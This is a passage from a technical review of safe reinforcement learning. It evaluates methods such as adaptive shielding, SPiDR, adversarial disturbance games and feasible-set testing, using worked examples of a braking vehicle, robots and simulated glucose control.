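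The filter's threshold of 80 mg/dL corresponds to ε = 10 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues set this margin at roughly twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main comparison of forecasters. But the errors they report by patient group on an unseen test set are much larger, with mean absolute errors ranging from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but its premise is doubtful for some patients. For the children with type 1, the typical error is three times the margin, so the premise can hold only if nearly all the large errors are underestimates.

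The forecaster adapts to each patient by fitting a set of weights to that patient's recent record. This lowered the error by 1 to 10 per cent compared with fixed weights for each type of diabetes, so most of the forecaster's accuracy does not come from this adaptation. The forecaster was trained on 15 simulated days for each age group and evaluated on another 5, so the data were split by day. Showing that a filter works for a new patient requires a split by patient, with the test patients' records kept out of both the forecaster's and the policy's training. Otherwise the filter may succeed partly because those records were used in training.

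The filter also needs a competent policy, because it chooses only among doses that the policy already favours. If those doses are all bad, it cannot choose a good one. This is why it barely helped PCPO, and why the fixed rules, which override the policy, sometimes did better there. The forecasting filter is also switched off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecasting errors made it repeatedly recommend rescue food. In that range, which includes the 70 mg/dL limit, the patient's safety depends on the policy and the simulator's own rules.

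This study was entirely in simulation. Meals followed a schedule that the policy could see, and simulated patients followed every recommendation the safety rules allowed. The paper warns that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

### Learning the hidden parameter during the episode

A fixed margin of 10 is too small for one patient and may be needlessly large for another. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the margin based on the forecaster's recent errors. It considers a robot with a varying parameter, such as friction or mass, that the policy cannot observe.

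The method predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand, and it refits the weights by least squares as the robot moves. The braking example would need only one weight, the speed lost per tenth of a second of full braking, which is 0.5 m/s for the nominal vehicle and 0.4 m/s with the load. If the vehicle brakes at a fifth of full force and loses 0.08 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of the expected 0.10, the weight must be 0.4. A filter using this weight will start full braking 12.5 m from the wall instead of 10 m. The policy also receives the weights, so it can change its behaviour without retraining.

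*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method for putting limits on forecasting errors, then sets the margin. For example, the margin can be the 95th smallest of the last 99 errors. If the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it stays within the margin with probability at least 95 per cent. A sudden change in friction violates this condition, because the earlier errors occurred under the old friction. The paper therefore uses an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin as new errors come in.

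This kind of adaptation takes time, and the vehicle still has to test its brakes before it needs them. The paper's formal constraint does not rule out collisions during this period. It limits the average cost per step as the number of steps goes to infinity, and a finite number of early collisions does not change that average. A test of an adaptive method should therefore report the cost of the first steps after a change separately from the cost of later steps.

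The method also changes training, by discouraging the policy from actions whose close neighbours have a high expected cost. On simulated robot tasks with hidden parameters that did not occur in training, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues report fewer safety violations than with the methods they compared, and a modest increase in running time. Because the method combines a changed training objective, an adaptive policy and a filter, runs with each part removed are needed to find out which of them the improvement comes from.

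### Training against disagreement among simulators

A designer can make training more cautious rather than correct the policy at run time. Two methods from 2023 do this using only the nominal simulator. RAMU, a risk-averse method by Queeney and Benosman, gives more weight to bad outcomes at every transition. An optimal-transport training method by Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues shifts the predicted next states in a harmful direction, up to a limited distance. SPiDR, by As and colleagues, instead starts from domain randomization and uses the randomized simulators to gauge where simulation can be trusted.

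During training, SPiDR sends each state and action to *n* simulators with randomly drawn parameters and compares their predictions of the next state. It then trains on a higher cost:

> c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a),

where v(s, a) is the variance of the predicted next state across the simulators, summed over the components of the state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Any constrained learning algorithm can then do the rest.

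Suppose the simulated vehicles weigh between 1,000 and 1,250 kg. While they coast at 10 m/s, they all reach the same next state, so the penalty is zero. After a tenth of a second of full braking, their speeds range from 9.5 to 9.6 m/s. With half the braking force, the range is half as wide, from 9.75 to 9.8 m/s, and the variance is a quarter as large. Gentle braking takes about twice as many steps to shed the same speed, so its total penalty is about half as large. The penalized cost thus favours a policy that brakes early and gently and keeps its full braking force in reserve, without anyone having to specify which masses are dangerous.

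The safety guarantee builds on the bound from the previous section, in which the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the distance between simulated and real dynamics. If λv is at least as large as that term for every state and action, the penalized cost in simulation is at least the real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalized cost within the budget also keeps the real cost within it.

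Whether λv really is that large depends on assumptions. The expected future cost must change smoothly with the state, which already rules out the vehicle and its wall. The set of possible states must be bounded, and some policy must exist that satisfies the penalized constraint. The simulators' predictions must always be spread out by some minimum amount. Most important, the real dynamics must lie within a distance ε of the average of the simulated ones, and so must each simulator. As and colleagues then prove that, with high probability,

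> largest distance between simulated and real dynamics ≤ C₁ v + C₂ ε + √(C₃ / n) + C₄ / n.

The last two terms shrink as the number of simulators grows. The term C₂ε does not, because it represents errors that all the simulators may share. If every simulated vehicle brakes immediately but the real one brakes a quarter of a second late, the delay causes no difference between the simulators' predictions, however many simulators there are. The penalty can then cover the delay only if λ happens to be large enough.

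### Results in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, each with a difference between training and test that the training did not cover.

| Task | Varied in training | Varied or added only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart swings up a pole | Motor strength | Length of the pole |
| Two-legged walker | Motor strength | Length of the torso |
| Four-legged runner | Strength of two sets of motors | Friction, density of the torso, strength of a third set |
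| Humanoid | Strength of the hip motors | Friction, strength of the knee motors |
| Point robot among hazards | Motor strength | Joint damping down to 0.6 of nominal, mass up to 5 per cent higher |
| Racing car | Parameters of a simple car model | Tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics |

Over five random seeds, SPiDR kept its average cost within the budget on all six tasks. Policies trained on the nominal simulator exceeded the budget on all six, as did policies trained with plain domain randomization. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, but on the racing car only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

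In these tests, the domain randomization policies were trained with one set of parameters randomized and then tested with changes in another. That failure is realistic, since designers do overlook parameters, but it is different from a failure on a system that the training range covers. For the racing car, As and colleagues also widened the range of the throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the car still exceeded its budget. They did not widen every parameter on every task, and they accept that a wider range would improve safety for some problems.

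SPiDR is also the only method in this group with results on hardware. One test used a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Its cost was the car's kinetic energy while touching an obstacle, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. The other used the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot that had to follow speed and direction commands, with a cost of 1 whenever any joint passed 75 per cent of its limit. All training took place in simulation, and each policy then ran five times on the car or ten times on the robot.

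Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but exceeded the budget by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. This is the strongest evidence so far that meeting the constraint in the training simulators is a poor predictor of meeting it on the real machine. Caution did not always reduce performance. The slower SPiDR car earned more reward than the domain-randomized car, which often drove past its goal. On the walking robot, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to hardware.

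On the walking robot, RAMU followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU had trained only on the nominal simulator, with its default settings. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomization was the main cause of RAMU's failures and note that the two approaches could be combined. The comparison is between two complete training setups, so it is weak evidence against risk-averse training itself.

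The simplest remedy is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. On the real car, training budgets of 7.5 and 0 lowered the cost but did not bring it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget requires the same caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate, while SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators disagree.

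The hardware results have one weakness as a test of safety on unseen systems, because trials on the same machine helped to choose λ. Nobody can calculate λ in advance, since the constants in the bound depend on the real system. As and colleagues first pick values that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then run the policy with the largest λ on the real machine and lower λ until the real cost comes close to the budget. For the car they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and report that 45 satisfied the constraint while still letting the car reach its goal. They argue that the first run is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later runs only improve performance. That may well be so, but a designer does not know before the first run whether the initial λ is large enough. A cleaner test would fix λ on one car and then run the policy, unchanged, on a second car with different tyres.

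## How should external disturbances be tested?

Suppose the braking vehicle has its nominal mass and brakes, but the road slopes down towards the wall at a gradient of about 10 per cent. Gravity then accelerates the vehicle towards the wall at 1 m/s², so full braking slows it by only 4 m/s², and it needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. The policy still starts braking 12 m from the wall, so the vehicle hits the wall at 2 m/s.

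A 25 per cent load had the same effect as the slope, but only because the policy braked fully. At half the braking force, the loaded vehicle slows at 2 m/s² and stops in 25 m, while the vehicle on the slope slows at 1.5 m/s² and needs 33 m. Extra mass reduces deceleration by the same percentage at every braking level, whereas an outside push reduces it by a fixed amount, so a sweep over masses can't replace a test with outside pushes.

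### Where a disturbance enters and what shape it takes

A disturbance can act on the policy's actions, its observations or the robot's motion. An action disturbance makes the motors do something other than what the policy commanded. An observation disturbance gives the policy a false reading without acting on the robot itself. A motion disturbance is an outside force, such as wind. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested all three on simulated robots in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*.

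They also varied the shape of the disturbance over time. White noise takes a new random value at every step. A step disturbance starts suddenly and stays, while an impulse lasts only briefly (two time steps in their tests). The periodic disturbances repeated as sawtooth or triangle waves. For the braking vehicle, each combination could imitate a real fault.

| Shape | On the action | On the observation | On the motion |
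|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Fluctuating brake pressure | Random error in each distance reading | Rough road |
| Step | Failure of one brake circuit | Sensor knocked out of alignment | Start of a downhill slope |
| Impulse | Brief loss of brake pressure | A single false echo | A bump from behind |
| Periodic | Warped brake disc | Vibrating sensor mount | Regular waves in the road surface |

An observation disturbance can cause a crash even when the brakes are strong enough. If the distance sensor reads 2.5 m too far, the policy starts to brake at a true distance of 9.5 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. The sensor still reads 2.5 m at impact, so a cost based on the reading would be zero. A test must therefore compute the cost from the true state.

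Simulators usually clip each command to the actuator's range, so the effect of an action disturbance depends on whether the tester adds it before or after clipping. A disturbance added before clipping can weaken full braking but never strengthen it. If it is added afterwards, it can give the simulated brakes more force than the real ones have.

### How large should it be?

A test report needs to give the size of a disturbance both in physical units and as a share of the *control authority*, the largest effect that the actuators can produce. Physical units let an engineer compare the disturbance with conditions where the system will be used. For example, a push of 1 m/s² matches a gradient of 10 per cent, and the engineer can check a map to see whether the route has one. For the vehicle, 1 m/s² is also 20 per cent of the maximum braking deceleration. At 100 per cent, the brakes could only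 hold the speed constant, so no policy could stop the vehicle, and a failed test would not count against the policy. Many simulators scale actions to between −1 and 1, so a "disturbance of 0.5" has no meaning outside the simulator unless the report also gives the scale.

The share must also be calculated for the right direction. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter on a simulated boat in a river with obstacles. The current reaches a speed of 2, while the boat's maximum speed is 1. The boat still avoided the obstacles in 97.6 per cent of episodes because it could steer across the current, even where it could not hold its position against it. The braking vehicle cannot steer out of danger in this way.

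### A push and a load together

On the slope, the vehicle with 25 per cent more mass slows at 3 m/s², because the extra mass reduces the braking to 4 m/s² and the slope reduces it by another 1 m/s². It needs 16.7 m to stop. Each change on its own adds 2.5 m to the nominal 10 m, so adding the two effects would predict 15 m.

An engineer who tests the changes separately could move the braking point to 13 m and pass both tests, but the loaded vehicle on the slope would then hit the wall at 4.7 m/s. Even a policy that adds both allowances and brakes at 15 m would hit it at 3.2 m/s. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to deceleration, so each equal drop in deceleration adds more distance than the last. Going from 5 to 4 m/s² adds 2.5 m, from 4 to 3 adds 4.2 m, and from 3 to 2 adds 8.3 m.

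The joint result also depends on whether the push is an acceleration or a force. Gravity on a slope accelerates every mass equally. A 1,000 N tailwind gives an empty 1,000 kg vehicle the same 1 m/s² but the loaded vehicle only 0.8 m/s², so the loaded vehicle stops in 15.6 m.

Combined changes can do less harm than single ones. In Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a hinged pole, most policies made smaller errors when the pole's length and mass both changed in the same direction than when only one of them changed. Larger changes can also do less harm than smaller ones. One policy had an average error of 17.3 when the physical parameters were 1.5 times their nominal values, but only 6.9 when they were 8 times as large. For a system like this, the tester has to run tests that combine changes.

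### Random noise is a mild test

Suppose the push on the vehicle changes at random every tenth of a second, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A stop takes about 2 seconds, so it includes about twenty pushes, which largely cancel out. Together they typically shift the stopping distance by half a metre, compared with 2.5 m for a steady push of 1 m/s². The policy's 2 m margin is enough in nearly every run with random pushes.

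Noise can even make a policy look safer. Suppose the distance sensor takes 100 readings a second with a random error of 0.5 m, and the policy begins full braking at the first reading of 12 m or less. In about seven runs out of eight, a low reading triggers the brakes before the vehicle reaches 12 m. A tester who tried only random sensor error would miss the crash that a steady 2.5 m error causes every time.

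*V-OCBF* tests disturbances by adding random noise to the steering command of a simulated vehicle that must pass an obstacle. The method learns a safety function from recorded data, and its filter changes the policy's action as little as possible while keeping that function from falling too fast. Tayal and colleagues added the noise after filtering, at 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the control range, and ran 500 trials with each of five random seeds. The share of safe trials fell from 98.3 per cent without noise to 97.9 per cent with the strongest noise. Three other filters had lower rates without noise, but none of the four filters' rates changed by more than half a percentage point at any noise level.

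The paper presents this as evidence that the filter tolerates errors in its model of the dynamics. But a model error usually pushes in the same direction whenever the vehicle is in the same state, so it doesn't cancel out as noise does. Another experiment in the paper tests model error directly, using a dynamics model given only a quarter of its normal training. The share of safe episodes fell to 96.3 per cent, which more than doubled the share of unsafe ones. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not train for adversarial disturbances.

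### A game against the disturbance

A tester can look for the most harmful disturbance instead of drawing disturbances at random. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The controller picks an action u at each step, and an adversary picks a disturbance a within fixed bounds. A function h(x) gives the safety margin in state x, which must never fall below zero. For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the wall.

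The *safety value function* is the smallest margin that ever occurs when both sides play as well as possible:

> V(x) = max over controllers π, min over adversaries μ, of the smallest h(xₜ) at any step t, starting from x.

It satisfies a recursion, in which x′ is the next state:

> V(x) = min { h(x), max over u, min over a, of V(x′) }.

The worst margin is either the current margin or the worst future one. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest *robust invariant set*, where some controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance within the bounds. From any other state, the worst disturbance eventually breaks the constraint, whatever the controller does.

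For the vehicle, the worst push is a constant 1 m/s² towards the wall, and the best response is to brake fully. At distance x and speed v, this gives V = x − v²/8. Without the push, V would be x − v²/10. A vehicle 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s is therefore safe if no push is possible, but with the push V is −0.5 m, so it would stop half a metre beyond the wall's position.

Repeating the calculation for one fixed policy shows whether the policy caused a crash or the crash was unavoidable from that state. At 30 m and 10 m/s, the best controller has a value of 17.5 m, while the policy that waits until 12 m to brake has a value of −0.5 m. The vehicle could have stopped, so the policy caused the crash.

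The recursion alone does not determine V. Tayal and colleagues, who use a version without an adversary, point out that any sufficiently low constant also satisfies it. Li and colleagues remove these false solutions by adding a discount factor γₕ just below 1:

> V(x) = (1 − γₕ) h(x) + γₕ min { h(x), max over u, min over a, of V(x′) }.

The present margin is never smaller than the worst margin to come, so including it makes V slightly too optimistic. This error vanishes as γₕ approaches 1. Li and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, repeatedly evaluating a controller against its worst adversary and then improving it converges to the largest robust invariant set.

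The proof does not extend to the neural networks used for continuous systems, so these were first checked on a point mass whose exact safe sets are known. The control can accelerate the mass by up to 1 unit and the disturbance by up to 0.5. At a speed of 1, the mass needs 0.5 units of distance to stop without a disturbance and 1 unit against the strongest disturbance. The learned boundaries of the safe sets closely matched the exact ones, with and without the disturbance.

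A controller that only maximizes safety would never drive towards the wall. Li and colleagues therefore trained another policy, which maximizes reward while a Lagrange multiplier penalizes actions with a low safety value. They tested it on a cart-pole whose pole had to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright, and on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to stay between two heights. The adversary could push with half the strength of the controls. Over five random seeds, the trained policies had no violations against the learned adversary, while a Lagrangian method and a method that computes the safe set without disturbances both had substantial violations. Without disturbances, the new policies earned about as much reward as the others. But they had considerable violations during training, and Li and colleagues limit the method to training in simulators.

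The test used the same adversary against all three methods. It had learned alongside the winning method, but had trained against the controller that only maximizes safety, not the reward-seeking policy in the test. It may therefore have missed weak points in all three policies. A stricter test would freeze each policy, train new adversaries against it from several random seeds, and report the worst result. Like a parameter sweep, this search could disprove a safety claim but not prove it.

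### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Wind does not study a policy and then blow at the worst moment, so guarding against such an adversary may waste reward.

But a tester can restrict the adversary to physically possible disturbances. The game already limits the size of the disturbance, and the tester can also limit how fast it changes. To do this, the tester adds the current disturbance to the state and lets the adversary choose only its rate of change. Suppose the push on the vehicle is zero when the brakes come on and can grow by at most 0.5 m/s² per second, up to 1 m/s². The vehicle then stops in 10.8 m instead of 12.5 m, and the policy passes.

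That result assumes the push is zero when braking starts. Under the same rate limit, the adversary could build up the full push during the last two seconds of the approach, and the vehicle would again need 12.5 m. The worst disturbance for this vehicle is a steady one, such as an ordinary hill. For a cart-pole, the worst push may reverse direction in time with the pole's swing, and a rate limit then removes patterns that no wind could produce.

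The right test also depends on the constraint. If the constraint limits expected cost, the test needs a realistic distribution of disturbances, including rare strong gusts, and data on such gusts are usually scarce. A worst-case test is right for a constraint that must hold at every step, and it requires knowing only the largest disturbance to expect. Li and colleagues' results without disturbances also suggest that the caution need not reduce reward much, though they cover only two simple tasks.

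### Does training against one disturbance protect against others?

In early experiments, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) used *safe-control-gym*, a software suite for testing robot controllers, to compare several methods on the cart-pole task. One of them, RAP, trains a policy against a population of adversaries that disturb its actions. The policy resisted random noise on its actions but was less robust to changes in the pole's length. Randomizing the pole's length during training made proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method with no cost limit, more robust.

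A year later, Glossop and colleagues used the same suite for a broader study. They compared PPO and another standard method, soft actor-critic (SAC), with RAP and with RARL, an earlier method that uses a single adversary. Here, RARL's adversary tapped the pole from outside. The researchers raised each disturbance from a level that most policies could handle until every policy failed. The tests used 25 episodes of up to 250 steps from one fixed starting state, although the starting state had varied in training.

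All four policies performed better under action disturbances than under disturbances to observations or motion. PPO kept nearly its full return under a constant action disturbance of up to 5 N. Periodic observation errors quickly reduced every policy's return to zero, but a brief observation error had little effect even when it was very large. The robust methods did not consistently beat the standard ones. Training with white noise did not help much either, as policies trained without it usually did best, even in noisy tests.

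An appendix to the study compares adversary strengths by average tracking error, where lower is better. The table shows the strength that worked best for RARL and RAP against the kind of disturbance used in training.

| Cart-pole test | PPO | RARL, trained against taps | RAP, trained against action disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Strong action noise | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
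| Weak taps on the pole | 20.1 | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Strong taps on the pole | 25.5 | 11.5 | 26.4 |
| Parameters 1.5 times nominal | 17.6 | 5.8 | 16.9 |

RAP was no better than PPO in most of these tests, and its training did not protect against taps or changed parameters. RARL's training did protect against changed parameters, but its error without any disturbance was fourteen times PPO's. Training against one kind of disturbance can therefore protect against another, but only a test will show whether it does and how much performance is lost in exchange.

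Domain randomization did better on this task. PPO trained on the widest range of masses and pole lengths, but without taps, had an error of 1.5 under taps, compared with 20.6 for plain PPO. On a quadrotor task, most of this advantage disappeared. All these figures measure task performance rather than how often the policies broke a constraint, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

### Disturbing a policy that has a safety filter

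*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it. A filter, called run-time assurance, uses a simple linear model to predict the tilt at the end of that time. If the predicted tilt is too large, a conventional controller takes over and acts at the shortest permitted interval. The tests covered a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with 100 episodes per condition and policies from a single training run.

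A sweep should test both lower and higher mass unless the physics rules one out, because the more dangerous direction depends on the system. With 30 per cent less mass, the filter intervened in 30.5 per cent of steps on the pendulum and 13.9 per cent on the cart-pole. With 30 per cent more mass, the rates were 5.0 and 0.8 per cent, and at nominal mass they were zero. A lighter pendulum moves faster than the filter's nominal model predicts. For the braking vehicle, extra mass increased the danger. Randomizing mass by up to 40 per cent in training cut interventions at the lighter mass to 0.0 per cent on the pendulum and 0.2 per cent on the cart-pole.

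Separate tests applied constant, periodic and impulse disturbances. The paper gives the maximum control input for each system, so the size of each disturbance can be expressed as a share of that maximum. Each cell of the table gives this share, followed by the percentage of steps in which the filter intervened.

| Disturbance | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 1.0 |
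| Constant, weak | 10 / 26.5 | 5 / 0.8 | 10 / 0.8 |
| Constant, strong | 25 / 88.5 | 10 / 10.1 | 20 / 1.1 |
| Periodic, weak | 15 / 5.1 | 7.5 / 2.4 | 16 / 1.1 |
| Periodic, strong | 25 / 77.2 | 12.5 / 5.4 | 30 / 1.0 |
| Impulse, weak | 25 / 38.4 | 10 / 0.9 | 20 / 1.1 |
| Impulse, strong | 50 / 42.0 | 20 / 0.0 | 40 / 1.0 |

Haroon and colleagues report that every episode ended safely. Under the strong constant torque, though, the conventional controller was in control of the pendulum for almost nine in ten steps, so that result is weak evidence about the learned policy. A report on a filtered policy should always give the intervention rate next to the violation rate.

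The paper calls the cart-pole substantially more robust than the pendulum, but the pushes on the cart-pole were also weaker relative to the controls. When a constant push was 10 per cent as strong as the controls, it caused interventions in 26.5 per cent of steps on the pendulum and 10.1 per cent on the cart-pole. The difference was much larger under the strong push for each system, at 88.5 and 10.1 per cent.

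The quadrotor's figures hardly change. The paper explains that the disturbances altered the total thrust, which moves the quadrotor up or down, while the filter checks its tilt. These tests therefore couldn't show whether the filter can handle a disturbance that tilts the quadrotor, such as a gust on one side.

The timing of disturbances also affects the results. On the pendulum, the weak periodic torque was 0.3 Nm at 1 Hz and the strong one was 0.5 Nm at 2 Hz, so the tests can't separate the effect of size from that of frequency. Impulses had a 5 per cent chance of occurring at each decision, so a policy that decides every 0.05 seconds receives about one per second, while one that decides every 0.4 seconds receives about one every eight seconds. Fixing the number of impulses per second would expose both policies equally.

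The undisturbed figures in the table match those of the policy trained with randomized mass, not the standard policy, so the disturbance tests seem to have used the more robust of the two. Haroon and colleagues also tested mass changes and disturbances only separately. A lighter pendulum under a constant torque would combine the mass change and the disturbance that caused the most interventions, and the braking calculation shows why that combination needs its own test.

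## From which starting states should a policy be tested?

Glossop and colleagues ran all their disturbance tests from a single starting state. This makes the disturbances easy to compare, but a policy in use will start from many other states. Even a test with many starting states can hide dangerous ones if the tester reports only the mean. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05. A policy is run from 100 equally likely starting states and always crashes from 4 of them but never from the other 96. Its mean cost is 0.04, so it passes. If those 4 states make up 20 per cent of starts in use, the mean cost is 0.20, four times the budget.

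The policy and the dynamics are the same in both cases. Only the mix of starts differs, and the expected cost is a weighted sum over that mix:

> C(π) = Σ ρ(s) V(s),

where ρ(s) is the probability of start s and V(s) is the policy's expected cost from it. If no start is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the cost in use is at most k times the cost in the test. In the example, k is 5. With a test result of 0.04 and a budget of 0.05, the policy is certain to pass only if k is at most 1.25. If the cases in use include starts that the test left out, no finite k exists and the test result gives no bound.

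A tester who records the cost from each start, not just the mean, can recompute the mean for any other mix of the same starts without rerunning the policy. A second policy that crashes in 4 per cent of runs from every start also has a mean cost of 0.04, but its mean is the same for every mix. The tester has to run each policy several times from each start to tell the two apart.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) replaces the limit on average cost with a separate limit for each starting state. The first policy would fail because its cost from four starting states is 1, but the second would pass. The paper applies the limit only to *feasible* starting states, because every policy would exceed it from the others.

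### Starts that no policy can handle

A state is feasible if at least one policy can keep the constraint from then on. The *feasible set*, also known as the viability kernel, contains all such states. For a vehicle at distance x from the wall and speed v, with a maximum braking deceleration b, a state is feasible if

> x ≥ v² / (2b).

A crash is the policy's failure only if another policy could have avoided it from the same starting state. With b = 5 m/s², no policy can avoid a crash when the vehicle starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, because it needs 10 m to stop. From 30 m at 12 m/s, it needs only 14.4 m, so stopping is possible. But the policy in the example brakes only when the vehicle is 12 m from the wall, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s (√(144 − 2 × 5 × 12)).

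Suppose a tester draws distances from 0 to 30 m and speeds from 0 to 15 m/s, with all combinations equally likely. A quarter of these starts are infeasible, so even a perfect policy would crash from them. Among the feasible starts, the policy stops the vehicle from every speed up to 10.95 m/s and crashes from every higher speed. It therefore crashes from 37 per cent of all starts but only 16 per cent of feasible starts.

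Some papers define feasibility for one particular policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy satisfies the constraint, and calls the policy feasible if this set is not empty. By that definition, a policy that brakes only in the last metre is feasible, because it can stop a vehicle approaching at 3 m/s. A test report should state whether its feasible set refers to the best possible policy or to the policy under test.

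Infeasible starts also make a worst-case result useless, because every policy crashes from them. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem in training. An adversary that can choose any start can choose an infeasible one, where every policy gets the same score and training can't improve it. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) avoids this with two objectives. From feasible starts, the policy maximizes reward within the constraint, and from infeasible starts it minimizes the worst future violation.

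A tester can score the two groups separately in the same way. From 8 m at 10 m/s, the example policy brakes at once and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s, the lowest speed possible. A policy that waited until 6 m would hit it at 6.3 m/s. The right measure of harm depends on the task. Impact speed is a natural measure for a vehicle that hits a wall once, but the total violation over the run is better for a patient whose glucose is low for hours. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to using only the worst violation in a run, because smaller violations then make no difference, however many there are. Their method, RESPO, minimizes the discounted total cost instead.

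*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for feasible and infeasible starts. FAITH trains a policy together with a learned safety filter. In its simplest test, a point on a line must stay between −1 and 1 and can accelerate by at most 1 unit. The reward is highest outside those limits. The starting position and velocity each lie between −1 and 1. One start in twelve is infeasible, meaning that even full braking cannot keep the point within the limits. That predicts about 341 infeasible starts among the 4,096 tested, and the sample contained 350. FAITH stayed within the limits from every feasible start. From the infeasible ones it overshot by 0.15 on average, the same as a controller that always brakes optimally.

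### How mismatch and disturbances shrink the feasible set

The load from the earlier examples cuts the vehicle's maximum deceleration to 4 m/s², and the load and slope together cut it to 3 m/s². A start 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s is feasible for the nominal vehicle but infeasible in both of these test cells. Stronger brakes would enlarge the feasible set, but a policy that must be safe for a range of vehicles can rely only on the weakest brakes in that range. Likewise, the robust invariant set in the previous section is the feasible set under the worst disturbances.

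The table shows the effect on the sample of starts from 0 to 30 m and 0 to 15 m/s, for the policy that brakes at 12 m.

| Maximum deceleration | Infeasible starts (%) | Crashes, all starts (%) | Crashes, feasible starts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25 | 37 | 16 |
| 4 m/s² | 31 | 43 | 18 |
| 3 m/s² | 40 | 51 | 18 |

The overall crash rate rises by 14 percentage points, almost entirely because more starts become infeasible. An engineer who saw only that rate might try to fix the policy, although preventing most of the added crashes would require better brakes or a lower speed limit. The crash rate for feasible starts would be just as misleading on its own, because it barely changes even though the vehicle has become much more dangerous to operate.

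The tester therefore has to work out the feasible starts separately for each test cell. So and colleagues treat the starting state and the physical parameters as a single set of initial conditions. In their car-following example, only some combinations of maximum acceleration and initial relative speed are feasible.

The result also depends on the model used in the calculation, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out. Suppose a tester assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² when the real brakes deliver 4 m/s². A crash after starting 11 m away at 10 m/s would then count against the policy, although no policy could have prevented it. If the tester's model underestimates the brakes, some of the policy's avoidable failures look unavoidable.

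### Estimating the feasible set

For most robots there is no formula like v²/(2b), and the tester has to estimate the feasible set.

One option is a *reachability computation* on a grid of states. The computer first marks every state that violates the constraint. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until no new marks appear. The unmarked states form the feasible set. With disturbances, the computer also marks a state if, for every action, some disturbance leads to a marked state.

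This method requires a model of the dynamics, and any error in the model carries over to the result. Rounding states to the nearest grid point can also put a state near the edge on the wrong side of it. The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each state variable, the vehicle's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points, while a system with six state variables needs a trillion.

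Another option is to run a strong *reference controller* from the same start. If it satisfies the constraint, the start is feasible. If it fails, either the start is infeasible or the controller isn't good enough. For this reason, So and colleagues treat only successes as reliable evidence. In their experiments, a start counts as feasible if any of the tested methods kept the system safe from that start in any training run. This estimate can miss feasible starts but should not include infeasible ones.

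There are two exceptions. The first is that a run can end before the danger arrives, as when a vehicle 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s coasts safely for one second. The run has to last long enough, or end in a state that is clearly safe, such as a standstill. The second, random dynamics, is harder, because a start with a 50 per cent chance of a crash still produces a safe run half the time. For this reason, So and colleagues limit their approach to deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, the tester needs repeated runs and a limit on the acceptable probability of violation.

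A score based on known successes also depends on which methods are compared. Suppose a policy is safe from 540 starts and all the methods together are safe from 600. Its score is 90 per cent. If a new method raises the total to 750, the score falls to 72 per cent, although the policy hasn't changed. Feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), the method proposed by So and colleagues, scores close to 100 per cent on all their tasks, so the other methods rarely succeeded where it failed. On most tasks, it also handled nearly all the starts that only one method could handle. However, all the methods may have failed from some feasible starts.

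Zhang and colleagues test a simulated humanoid robot that is pushed at the start of each episode and must keep out of an area that represents a person. Nobody knows the exact feasible set, so they group together the starts from which every method failed, but are careful not to call them infeasible. From these starts, FAITH entered the protected area least deeply, by 0.153 on average compared with 0.165 for the next best method. That difference is small compared with the variation between episodes (standard deviations of 0.184 and 0.140).

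A related test avoids the problem by starting the robot at rest outside the protected area. These starts are all feasible because the robot can stand still. An obvious safe action like this proves feasibility without any computation.

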